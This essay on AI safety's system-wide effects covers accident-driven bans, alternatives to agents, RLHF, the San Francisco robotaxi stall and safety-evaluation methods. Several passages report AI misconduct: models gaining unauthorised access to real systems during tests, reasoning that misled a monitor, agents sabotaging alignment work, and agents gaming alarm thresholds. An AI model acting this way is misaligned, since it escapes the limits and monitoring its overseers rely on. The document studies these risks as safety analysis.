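Preventing the early failure avoids 10 units of harm but gives up a chance s of avoiding 100. A measure that only delays failure therefore increases expected harm when s is above 10%, the early failure's harm divided by the later one's. By the same rule, sacrificing the village to save the town would reduce expected deaths only if it had more than a one in 15 chance of working.

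If the later disaster would be human extinction, the break-even chance of a ban is tiny. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would be about 800,000 times smaller than one that killed everyone, so even a very small chance of a ban would count against a measure that left the later risk unchanged. But a small reduction in the later risk would justify the measure. If an early disaster had a 1% chance of bringing a ban, the measure would have to cut the later risk by only about 0.4%, with the same values of p. The argument depends on whether early disasters reduce the later risk more by leading to bans than safety work does by making later systems safer.

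### Would a disaster bring a ban?

Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne develop this version of the argument in *AI Survival Stories*. They imagine an AI system that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Since the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing an accident may therefore remove the event that would have persuaded people to ban more powerful systems. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near miss to push for a ban.

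Proponents of this argument think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it and if there is no easy fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island, a reactor accident that injured nobody, helped make it much harder to build nuclear plants. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but no country has banned them. A ban can also protect a worse alternative. Coal-fired power stations have killed far more Americans through air pollution than nuclear plants have.

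The paper suggests that this reasoning may favour holding companies liable after an accident rather than licensing their systems beforehand, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accident. That would be a dangerous reason to choose liability. But the paper says its argument does not show that any particular accident should be allowed to happen, since a single accident may hardly change the chance of a ban.

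Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in their published reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. AI companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late for a ban to help. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they were powerful enough to take over, giving no warning. Sterri and Skjelbred also point out that preventing minor accidents teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones, and that campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident would find it hard to cite it convincingly as a reason for a ban.

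Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they don't support causing or allowing accidents, only making better use of those that happen. This answers most of the ethical objection, but it also removes the conflict with safety work, since people can try to prevent every accident and still push for stronger laws after the ones they fail to prevent.

### What people learn from small failures

Research on rocket launches supports the idea that organisations learn from failure. Vinit Desai and Peter Madsen found that organisations launching rockets, satellites and shuttles learned more from failures than from successes and retained the knowledge for longer, according to CU Denver. Morgan writes in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen recommends learning from smaller, cheaper mistakes. But launch failures are hard to hide, and these organisations learned to launch more reliably rather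 than to stop launching.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same mistake when they treat a release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and they acknowledge that the cases show how warning signs come to seem acceptable but not how often this ends in failure.

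*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted the incidents. It also quotes an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that people often adopt a precaution only after a disaster. The checklists that *AI Safety* exempts came partly from earlier crashes.

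The AI industry is not well organised for this kind of learning. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases lack the investigators that aviation has. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. Many reported incidents are minor, so serious ones may get a response more often.

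Small failures still happen, and some companies respond to them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same reckless behaviour before, but its tests before release had not revealed how severe it could be. The company also withdrew its initial July explanation, which had attributed the incidents mostly to operational mistakes.

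Anthropic added tests and monitoring, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, the model involved in the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The incidents may not have caused this improvement, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to changes in training. The newer models also identified the exercise as a simulation, so they might behave differently when the harm is real.

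One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning misled it, though other safeguards would have caught the incident. This monitor is an example of a fallible bottleneck. Anthropic did not halt development in response, but it cites the difficulty of testing as one reason it supports a coordinated slowdown across the industry.

Tests like these weaken the third premise because they can make failures happen earlier. If researchers provoke a failure in a properly isolated system, they can learn from it while the system is weaker and nobody gets hurt. This works only if the test is realistic enough to reveal the problem and the developer is willing to delay or cancel a release because of the results.

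## AI agents and the alternatives they might displace

A city that limits cars can tell people to take the bus, but a company that cancels the release of an AI agent has no such obvious alternative to offer. Researchers have proposed several, but the argument about public transit applies to AI agents only if an alternative is available, does less harm than the improved agent, and loses users because agents became safer.

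### Systems that predict instead of acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. For example, instead of installing a software update as an agent might, it would estimate the chance that installing the update breaks something. The paper divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. The Scientist AI design limits goal-directedness and affordances but lets intelligence grow.

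Today's chatbots learn first by imitating human writing and then from rewards for answers that people approve of. Bengio and his co-authors think that imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards can encourage flattery or deception. A Scientist AI would learn from the same writing, but if an article says a drug works, the training data would record only that the author said so. The system would have to estimate separately whether the drug works. Training would reward good explanations of a fixed set of data, and the reward would never depend on what happens when people act on an answer.

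Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that such training would rarely produce a dangerous system. They group possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

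If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and C to be small because training never rewards that coordination. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The method for separating facts from claims is so far a list of requirements rather than a finished algorithm.

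The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters because a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it how to reach a goal, carry out its advice, report the result and ask again.

No one can use a Scientist AI yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, the Montreal non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 with $40 million, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first product is meant to be a guardrail that checks what other companies' agents are about to do. If the chance of some harm is one in 10,000 when an agent does nothing and one in 1,000 when it acts, a guardrail that tolerates only a doubling of that chance would block the action.

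The best-developed alternative to agents would therefore enter the market as safety equipment for agents. LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that LawZero would have "won" if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product. He is right if those models are safe, but customers might also stop buying guardrails for models that only seem safe.

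### Many narrow services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that society could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Agents would be one kind of product among many. A translation system might need to know a lot about the world, but it wouldn't need goals beyond producing a good translation.

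Narrow AI services already exist, but the industry has moved away from building a separate system for every job. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) for neglecting foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The same model can translate a contract, summarise it and write code to file it. General models displaced many specialised ones because they were capable and convenient, and there is little sign that safety was the reason.

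Services might not be safer, either. Drexler acknowledges that they could empower bad actors, addict their users or help someone build a dangerous agent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that if a dangerous ability came from combining many simple components, safeguarding one of them would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that component without the safeguards.

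### Agents with less autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping agents but limiting how much they control. It distinguishes five levels of control.

| Type of system | What the AI model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | nothing about how the program runs | the whole program |
| Router | which path the program takes | how each path works |
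| Tool call | how to use a tool, and with what inputs | what the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | what new code to write and run | little after the initial request |

They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that agents below the top level of autonomy offer a better balance of risks and benefits. They base this on a review of products and earlier research, not on accident rates at each level.

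Unlike a Scientist AI, this alternative is easy to get. Users can set a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code to ask permission before it acts, or let it carry out many steps from a single instruction. The safer alternative may be the same product with one setting changed, and a user who regrets granting more autonomy can undo it in seconds. A company might find this harder if it has already dismissed the people who checked the agent's work.

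Safer agents could easily displace closely supervised ones, because fear of mistakes is a major reason people approve every step an agent takes. But letting agents work on their own is also faster and cheaper, so people might choose it even if agents became no safer.

### Human skills and institutions

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. If AI does more of the work, these institutions need people less, even when every agent does what its owner asks.

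Human-run institutions are the alternative most like public transit, because they already exist and can decay when people stop using them. A software company that replaces its junior programmers with agents may later lack senior programmers who can tell when the agents are wrong. The agents' reliability would contribute to that displacement, since a company can't hand a department over to agents that need constant correction.

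The case for keeping human institutions is that someone has to be able to notice an AI system's errors and overrule it, which requires skills as well as legal authority. Human institutions aren't safer in general, since people make mistakes, take bribes and crash cars.

Google DeepMind's plan excludes gradual disempowerment because it is a structural risk, which cannot be prevented just by changing a single system's alignment or safety controls. That is a reasonable limit for a technical plan, but the plan could meet its goals while human institutions decay, though this decay is so far only a prediction.

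### Did alignment research make chatbots saleable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety work that is said to have promoted risky AI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano helped develop the method as alignment research. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

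Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF added little to the commercial value of AI at the time because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He also thought that other researchers would have developed RLHF anyway, and that avoiding it would at best have left an "overhang" of abilities that models had but nobody had yet used, which might then have appeared more suddenly later.

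In the discussion below the essay, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of all AI investment, using the critic's estimate of the total, and might bring forward AI with human-level general abilities by one or two weeks. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed such AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money sped up advanced AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment does. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives about three to ten weeks.

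These are guesses from early 2023, based on thin evidence. Christiano cited comparisons he had seen in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning, was modestly better than text-davinci-002, trained without it. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, and thought its erratic behaviour made it commercially unviable. That example relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.

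Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF reduces both the blame for its side effects and the credit for its benefits. He answered that doing something sooner still matters, and that the harm from faster AI progress has to be weighed against the benefit to alignment.

Other critics doubt that RLHF made AI much safer. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that RLHF rewards answers that evaluators find convincing, even false ones. If so, RLHF may have improved AI products more than it made them safer.

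RLHF is good evidence that alignment research can help sell AI, but weak evidence of lock-in. The debate over RLHF was about how much sooner it would make advanced AI arrive. Most people who started using ChatGPT were not switching from a safer AI system, and the most likely alternative to ChatGPT was another chatbot, trained by imitation. To show lock-in, a critic would have to show that ChatGPT's success drew money or researchers away from a safer design that would otherwise have worked.

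### How much supervision people give up

Trust in an agent can also cause lock-in. If an agent rarely makes mistakes, users may stop checking its work, much as drivers using partial automation become less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues argue that misplaced trust lets one failure lead to others, as when an attacker tricks an agent into revealing private data and then uses it to find more victims.

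Suppose a human reviewer catches 90% of an agent's serious errors.

| Serious errors per 10,000 tasks | Tasks reviewed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | 10 |
| 50 | all | 5 |
| 50 | 20% | 41 |
| 10 | none | 10 |

Making the agent twice as safe halves the harm if people keep reviewing everything, but roughly quadruples it if they cut back to reviewing only a fifth of the tasks. The agent would have to become ten times as safe before people could stop reviewing altogether without letting more errors through. But reviewing takes time, so a company might reasonably accept a few more errors to get much more work done.

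Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show how users respond when an agent becomes safer.

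### What agents can do

In the largest study of agents' tools, *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that an agent can call to do something outside the language model. Stein divided tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that take action, such as editing a file or sending an email.

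Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. A narrow tool might only let an agent send cryptocurrency through one exchange, while a tool that lets it click anywhere on a screen allows it to do almost anything its user can. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads of the programs that package them. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

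The study measures use by downloads, which were available for about 42,500 of the tools, but downloads don't show whether anyone ran a tool. The data also start in the month Anthropic introduced the standard that these tools follow, so the first figures describe a very young market. The tools also don't show how much autonomy users give an agent, because a user can require approval for every click.

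A growing share of downloads for action tools doesn't prove displacement, either. If total downloads grew tenfold while the share for action tools rose from 27% to 65%, downloads of other tools would still have grown almost fivefold.

This evidence does not show that safety caused the growth. Stein attributes the shift to general-purpose tools and does not test safety as a cause. More capable models or lower prices could produce the same trend. Separating these causes would require something like a trial in which a company gives a new safeguard to only some users and keeps the model and price the same for everyone.

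Some signs suggest that safety affects adoption. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, and that the head of AI research at KPMG Canada thinks fear of catastrophic failure has held companies back. Patriquin also writes that, according to a RAND report, investment in trust and security could encourage adoption. These are expert opinions, and they fit the idea that companies won't use agents for important work until the agents reach a minimum level of safety.

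### Safety research for the current design

Safety research could also entrench today's AI if it applies only to today's AI. Google DeepMind's plan explicitly assumes that developers will keep using the current approach, defined as learning and search with growing amounts of computing power and data, plus more efficient algorithms. The plan focuses on safeguards that developers could quickly add to existing training methods.

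The plan justifies this choice by how little time there may be. It says powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, in which case a safeguard for a design that nobody is building would not help. It also recommends some investment in slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI.

Its reasons for expecting the current approach to last resemble a description of lock-in. Companies have bought expensive equipment for the approach, and engineers have learned the skills it requires. The cost of training the most advanced models grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, or roughly a thousandfold. As long as the approach keeps working, investors have less reason to fund an unproven rival, and switching could make existing equipment obsolete. Rising costs, however, make a cheaper alternative more attractive.

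These increasing returns come mostly from commercial investment, but safety research adds to them by producing tests and safeguards that a new design would lack. According to the plan, many of its proposals would no longer be appropriate if a different approach took over.

But the current approach includes more than the current kind of agent. The plan's examples of alternatives to that approach are AI that makes minimal use of learning, and computer emulations of human brains. A Scientist AI would still be a neural network trained with a lot of computing power, so its developers could use the same chips and many of the same engineers. The obstacle for LawZero is more likely to be money than incompatible technology. LawZero had about 40 employees in July 2026, while investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March.

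Williams (2025) goes much further in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, claiming that whichever form of advanced AI comes first will become irreversible, but this is speculation.

### If agents are coming anyway

The most direct reply to all this is that companies will build agents whether or not they are safe. Bengio and colleagues describe strong reasons to do so, including military competition and profit, and cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. With so much at stake, a researcher who refuses to make agents safer probably won't stop anyone from building them, and the agents will be more dangerous. Bengio's team partly accepts this reply, since it offers the Scientist AI as a guardrail in case society builds agents despite the risks.

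This reply is convincing about whether agents will exist, but less so about where people will use them. If a hospital won't let agents change prescriptions until they are reliable, making them safer could displace a pharmacist rather than a more dangerous agent. That might still be good for patients if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the pharmacist.

The alternatives may also be less useful than agents. Someone who wants to book a flight gains little from a system that only predicts which flights will be late. Bengio and colleagues argue that science doesn't need agents, because a system can suggest informative experiments by predicting their results. A Scientist AI could therefore compete with agents in research and forecasting, but much less in running errands, and safer agents don't displace an alternative where it can't do the job.

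Some of the work on today's agents would still be useful if a better design appeared. Methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, inspecting its internal workings or catching dangerous actions could help with a Scientist AI too. Work on choosing better rewards would carry over less well, because a Scientist AI is never rewarded in training for its effects on the world.

Safe agents might even help build the alternatives. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool packages published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so agents already help write the software that other agents depend on. They could also help write software for a Scientist AI. In its plan, DeepMind similarly hopes that aligned systems will help align their successors.

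A misaligned agent could sabotage such work in ways that people would struggle to detect. Bengio's team considers it particularly dangerous to use agents to design superintelligent AI, and would rather use a Scientist AI for that too. But this risk is an argument for better alignment work, because the more trustworthy agents become, the more safely people can use them to develop something better.

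### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The comparison with cars fits human supervision and skills best, because people already rely on them and can lose them. Even in these cases, nobody has measured how much of the loss safer agents would cause. The comparison fails in several ways for AI agents in general.

- Buses have a long safety record. A Scientist AI has no users, so nobody can enter its harm per use in the sum for system risk. Agents might prevent it from being built, but they can't take passengers from it.
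- Miles are easier to compare than tasks. An agent's task might be to correct a spelling mistake or to move a million dollars, so harm per task could fall simply because people gave agents more easy work.
- Robotaxi passengers can't decide how carefully the car drives. Users of software agents can often choose which tools an agent has and when it must ask for permission.
- A bus competes with a robotaxi, but a predictor can work inside an agent as its guardrail. The same technology can be an alternative to agents and a reason to use more of them.
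- Street space is one of the best arguments for public transit, and software agents don't fill up streets. They do compete with other kinds of AI for chips and researchers, but companies can make more chips more easily than a city can widen its centre.
- Car crashes mostly happen one at a time. Many agents run on the same underlying model, so a single bad update could make them fail together.
- People can change a software setting in seconds, whereas rebuilding a tram line takes years. Human expertise is more like the tram line, because a company that has stopped training people can't replace experienced staff overnight.

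## How to evaluate safety work at the level of the whole system

A test of one AI agent can measure how often it makes a dangerous mistake, but not which alternatives people abandon once the agent is good enough, or what happens when hundreds of copies make the same sensible choice at once. On 20 December 2025, for example, a fleet of cautious self-driving cars disrupted traffic in San Francisco.

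### When caution causes a traffic jam

That afternoon, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation before it crosses. The company had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that the responses came late, and some cars waited in the road.

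The best figures come from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator on behalf of the city's emergency services. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. (A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stoppages with cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.)

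In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. In the other 64 or so, someone had to. One of those cars blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Stalled Waymos also held up Muni vehicles in seven reported incidents, one for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, on a day when they received about 40% more emergency calls than usual. Reports about the cars peaked between six and eight in the evening, after Waymo had suspended its service.

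The city says it can't cleanly separate the harm the cars did from the harm the power cut did. Most of the emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, and the filing attributes no death or injury to the delays. But even a fatal delay wouldn't appear in Waymo's figures for injury crashes per mile, because a parked car that blocks an ambulance hasn't crashed.

Simple arithmetic shows why the cars' requests for help, normally harmless, became a hazard. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends five. Every car gets an answer almost immediately. If a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. With half as many cars on the road, there would be 15 requests a minute and no backlog. The harm done by one car's request therefore depends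 on how many other cars are asking, so nobody could discover it by testing a single car.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the jam showed some robotaxis blocking others. He suggested that clearing them in the right order may be difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent. He also speculated that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays spiral. Waymo later confirmed that there was a backlog.

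Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". If that means fewer requests for help, each crossing might become slightly riskier while the fleet as a whole does less harm. An engineer who tested only one car at one dark junction could easily prefer the old rule, because that test would miss any benefit across the fleet.

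### Testing agents together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways groups of agents can fail. Agents that share a goal may choose incompatible actions, which the report calls miscoordination. Agents with different goals may end up in a conflict that leaves all of them worse off than a deal would have. Agents that should compete may collude, as when pricing software learns to keep prices high. The report also describes seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including feedback loops, private information and dependence on the same few underlying models.

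In one of its experiments, also about emergency vehicles, the researchers trained one language model on the American convention of moving right to let an ambulance pass and another on an Indian convention of moving left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, while models without this training failed in two. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, and cars that could communicate with each other might avoid the problem. But each model followed its own rules correctly, so it would have passed a test in its home country.

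Small errors can also add up. Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked how many factual questions a reader of each version could still answer. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy, which an evaluator who looked at only one rewrite might accept as minor.

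One recommendation is to test agents in groups, including with agents they haven't encountered before, and to check whether simulations match real use. This is hard because agents from rival companies will interact in the world, but the companies may not want to share them for testing.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the cause of a failure by reproducing it in simulation. Researchers write down the rules of interaction they suspect of causing it and vary those rules one at a time. They then test remedies in the same simulation and compare the results with evidence from real systems. The team has used the method to study herding in a simulated news feed, where it varied the order of posts and whether agents could see how many likes each had. For a robotaxi fleet, researchers could vary the number of cars, the rule for requesting help and the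 number of remote staff until they found the combinations that cause a jam.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear instead as a patchwork of agents, none of which has such broad abilities alone. For example, one agent could search for company filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse them, while a coordinator assembled the report.

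"Distributional AGI Safety" proposes four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade services, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside controls such as liability law and insurance. Evaluators would attack groups of agents to find weaknesses, and watch for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone. Some of the thresholds that trigger an alarm would stay secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

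Much of this system doesn't exist yet. The proposal also includes "circuit breakers" that slow or halt agents when activity looks dangerous, but in San Francisco stopping was itself dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues recommend graded responses and safe ways to restart, but a circuit breaker still needs as much testing as the agents it would stop.

### Looking outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. An AI model that writes it doesn't have access to the web page behind the link, so it can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones. Email scanners and lists of dangerous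 websites are better placed to catch the attack.

An evaluator who accepts this argument would ask how much risk a model adds beyond what people can do without it, and where a safeguard would work best. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, by this standard, openly available models added little risk in automatically finding software flaws but substantial risk in creating intimate images without consent. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview have since become very good at finding software flaws, so that judgement is probably out of date, and evaluators would have to repeat such comparisons often.

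Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and its title claims more than its text. They accept that models should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to them, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that the choice should be made case by case. That is a better rule for an evaluator than always preferring one or the other.

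Accidents have a longer tradition of study. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whom *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes, wrote that "safety is a system property, not a component property". With John Thomas she developed a practical guide to her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, wrote for engineers working on real systems. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four steps:

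1. Define the losses to prevent and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw who or what controls each part, and what information comes back.
3. Find the control actions that would be dangerous in some circumstances.
4. Work out how those circumstances could arise.

According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies the method to AI, it can be dangerous to take an action, fail to take it, or take it at the wrong time. The power cut includes an example of each. The table is a simplified version of what an analyst might have written beforehand, with delay to emergency services as the loss to prevent.

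| Controller | Action | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Car | stops and asks for confirmation | many cars ask at once while standing in traffic |
| Remote staff | tell the car to proceed | the answer comes too late |
| Waymo's managers | suspend the service | cars are already stuck in the road |
| Emergency dispatchers | ask Waymo to move a car | nobody answers the hotline |

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every part of a control loop works properly, and this applies to the table as well. The analyst then turns each row into a requirement. For example, a car that has waited more than a minute should pull over, and the hotline should have enough staff for the busiest hour rather than the average one.

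In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used documents published by real companies to apply STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally. In their analysis, a safeguard that works in principle can still fail because it acts too slowly, and the published documents often leave it unclear who has to act. They can't tell whether the companies have settled these matters in private.

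STPA is good for finding what to include when adding up a system's risk, but it doesn't supply the numbers. Different analysts would also draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

### The theory of second best

Making one part of a system better, and no part worse, doesn't always improve the whole. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why. An economy has to meet certain conditions to get the most out of its resources. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if it can't meet one of them, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. A change that would help if all the other conditions were met can therefore do harm when one of them isn't.

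City transport is a simple example. Suppose that a car trip costs the driver $5 and causes delays that cost other people $4, which the driver doesn't pay. A bus ride costs the city $3 to provide, but the fare is only $1. One traveller values the extra convenience of the car at $3. Subtracting this from the $5 cost makes the car trip equivalent to a $2 bus ride for her, so she takes the bus for $1.

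An economist then persuades the city to raise the bus fare to the trip's real cost, $3. The rider now prefers to drive. Her trip costs society $6 ($5 plus $4, minus $3 for her convenience) instead of $3. The fare is now correct, but society is $3 worse off because drivers still don't pay for the delay they cause. If they did, the higher fare would do no harm, since she would take the bus anyway.

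Safety work is a similar correction to one part of a flawed system, and a little calculus shows when the flaws matter. Let b be what users gain from one more unit of an option, after their own costs but before subtracting any harm. For a small improvement in an agent's safety, the gain to society is

agent's use × cut in its harm per use + the sum, over all options, of (b − h) × change in use

The first part is the direct benefit, and the rest comes from people changing what they do. If users bear all the harm themselves, they use an option until b equals h, so the brackets are zero and small changes in use neither help nor hurt. An evaluator could then ignore rebound and displacement. If users bear none of the harm, they use it until b is zero, and each extra unit of use leaves society worse off by the full h.

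When a safer system gets used more, evaluators with little time should first measure the extra use whose harm falls on other people. A passenger deciding whether to take an extra robotaxi trip considers her own risk of being in a crash, at least roughly, but not the risk that the car will hold up an ambulance.

Lipsey and Lancaster showed that improving one part of a system *need not* improve the whole. They did not show that it usually doesn't, so their theory is not an argument against safety work. Evaluators have to estimate the net effect on the whole system in each case.

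### A procedure

An evaluation of a safety technique could go through these steps.

1. **Name the decision and the baseline.** A funder deciding whether to pay for the technique needs to know what would happen without it. A regulator deciding which conditions to attach needs to compare the result with the best attainable alternative.
2. **Estimate harm per use in real conditions.** Count harm to third parties, and don't assume that a reduction measured in a laboratory will hold elsewhere.
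3. **Estimate how much use will grow.** Consider also how quickly developers can respond, as Trammell advises.
4. **Find out what the new use replaces.** A task that would otherwise have gone to a more dangerous tool counts in the technique's favour.
5. **Look for harm that depends on numbers.** STPA can help to find queues and shared faults, and simulations can help to estimate their size.
6. **Ask what it would take to go back.** The answer determines whether people can safely wait and see.
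7. **Calculate a range.** Use low, central and high values for everything that is uncertain.
8. **If harm might rise, look for a paired measure.** This is a second measure that limits the unwanted response, such as a bus lane, a licence or a rule that keeps human review in place. Then repeat the calculation.

Guest and colleagues recommend a shorter version to governments and foundations that fund alignment work. They suggest that funders ask how much a project would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, how much it might increase that risk, and whether anything could prevent the increase. They also suggest that outside experts try to find flaws in the answers. These questions are easier to use than the eight steps, but funders can answer them without numerically estimating how people will respond.

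### A worked case

Suppose AI agents do 100 million office tasks a year and cause 1 unit of harm per million tasks. People do another 40 million tasks with AI help, and a human checks every result, so these tasks cause only 0.2 units of harm per million. A new technique then halves the agents' harm rate to 0.5 units per million. Agents take over all 40 million reviewed tasks and add 10 million that nobody did before, bringing their total to 150 million a year.

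Total harm was 108 (100 × 1 + 40 × 0.2) before the technique and is now 75 (150 × 0.5), so the technique has cut harm by nearly a third. But if people had kept working as before, harm would have fallen to 58 (100 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.2). Of the 17-unit difference, 12 units come from moving the 40 reviewed tasks to agents, which still cause two and a half times as much harm per task as reviewed work does, and 5 come from the 10 new tasks.

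Total harm would rise only if agents took on more than 216 million tasks (108 divided by 0.5). Judging whether that is plausible is much easier than predicting exactly how many tasks they will do.

The estimate of harm per task matters just as much. With 150 million tasks, total harm falls only if the technique cuts the agents' harm per task by more than 28%. A technique that halves harm in tests could fall short of that if real tasks are messier than the test tasks. The table shows how much the result can vary.

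| Case | Agents' harm per million tasks | Agent tasks (millions) | Reviewed tasks (millions) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technique | 1 | 100 | 40 | 108 |
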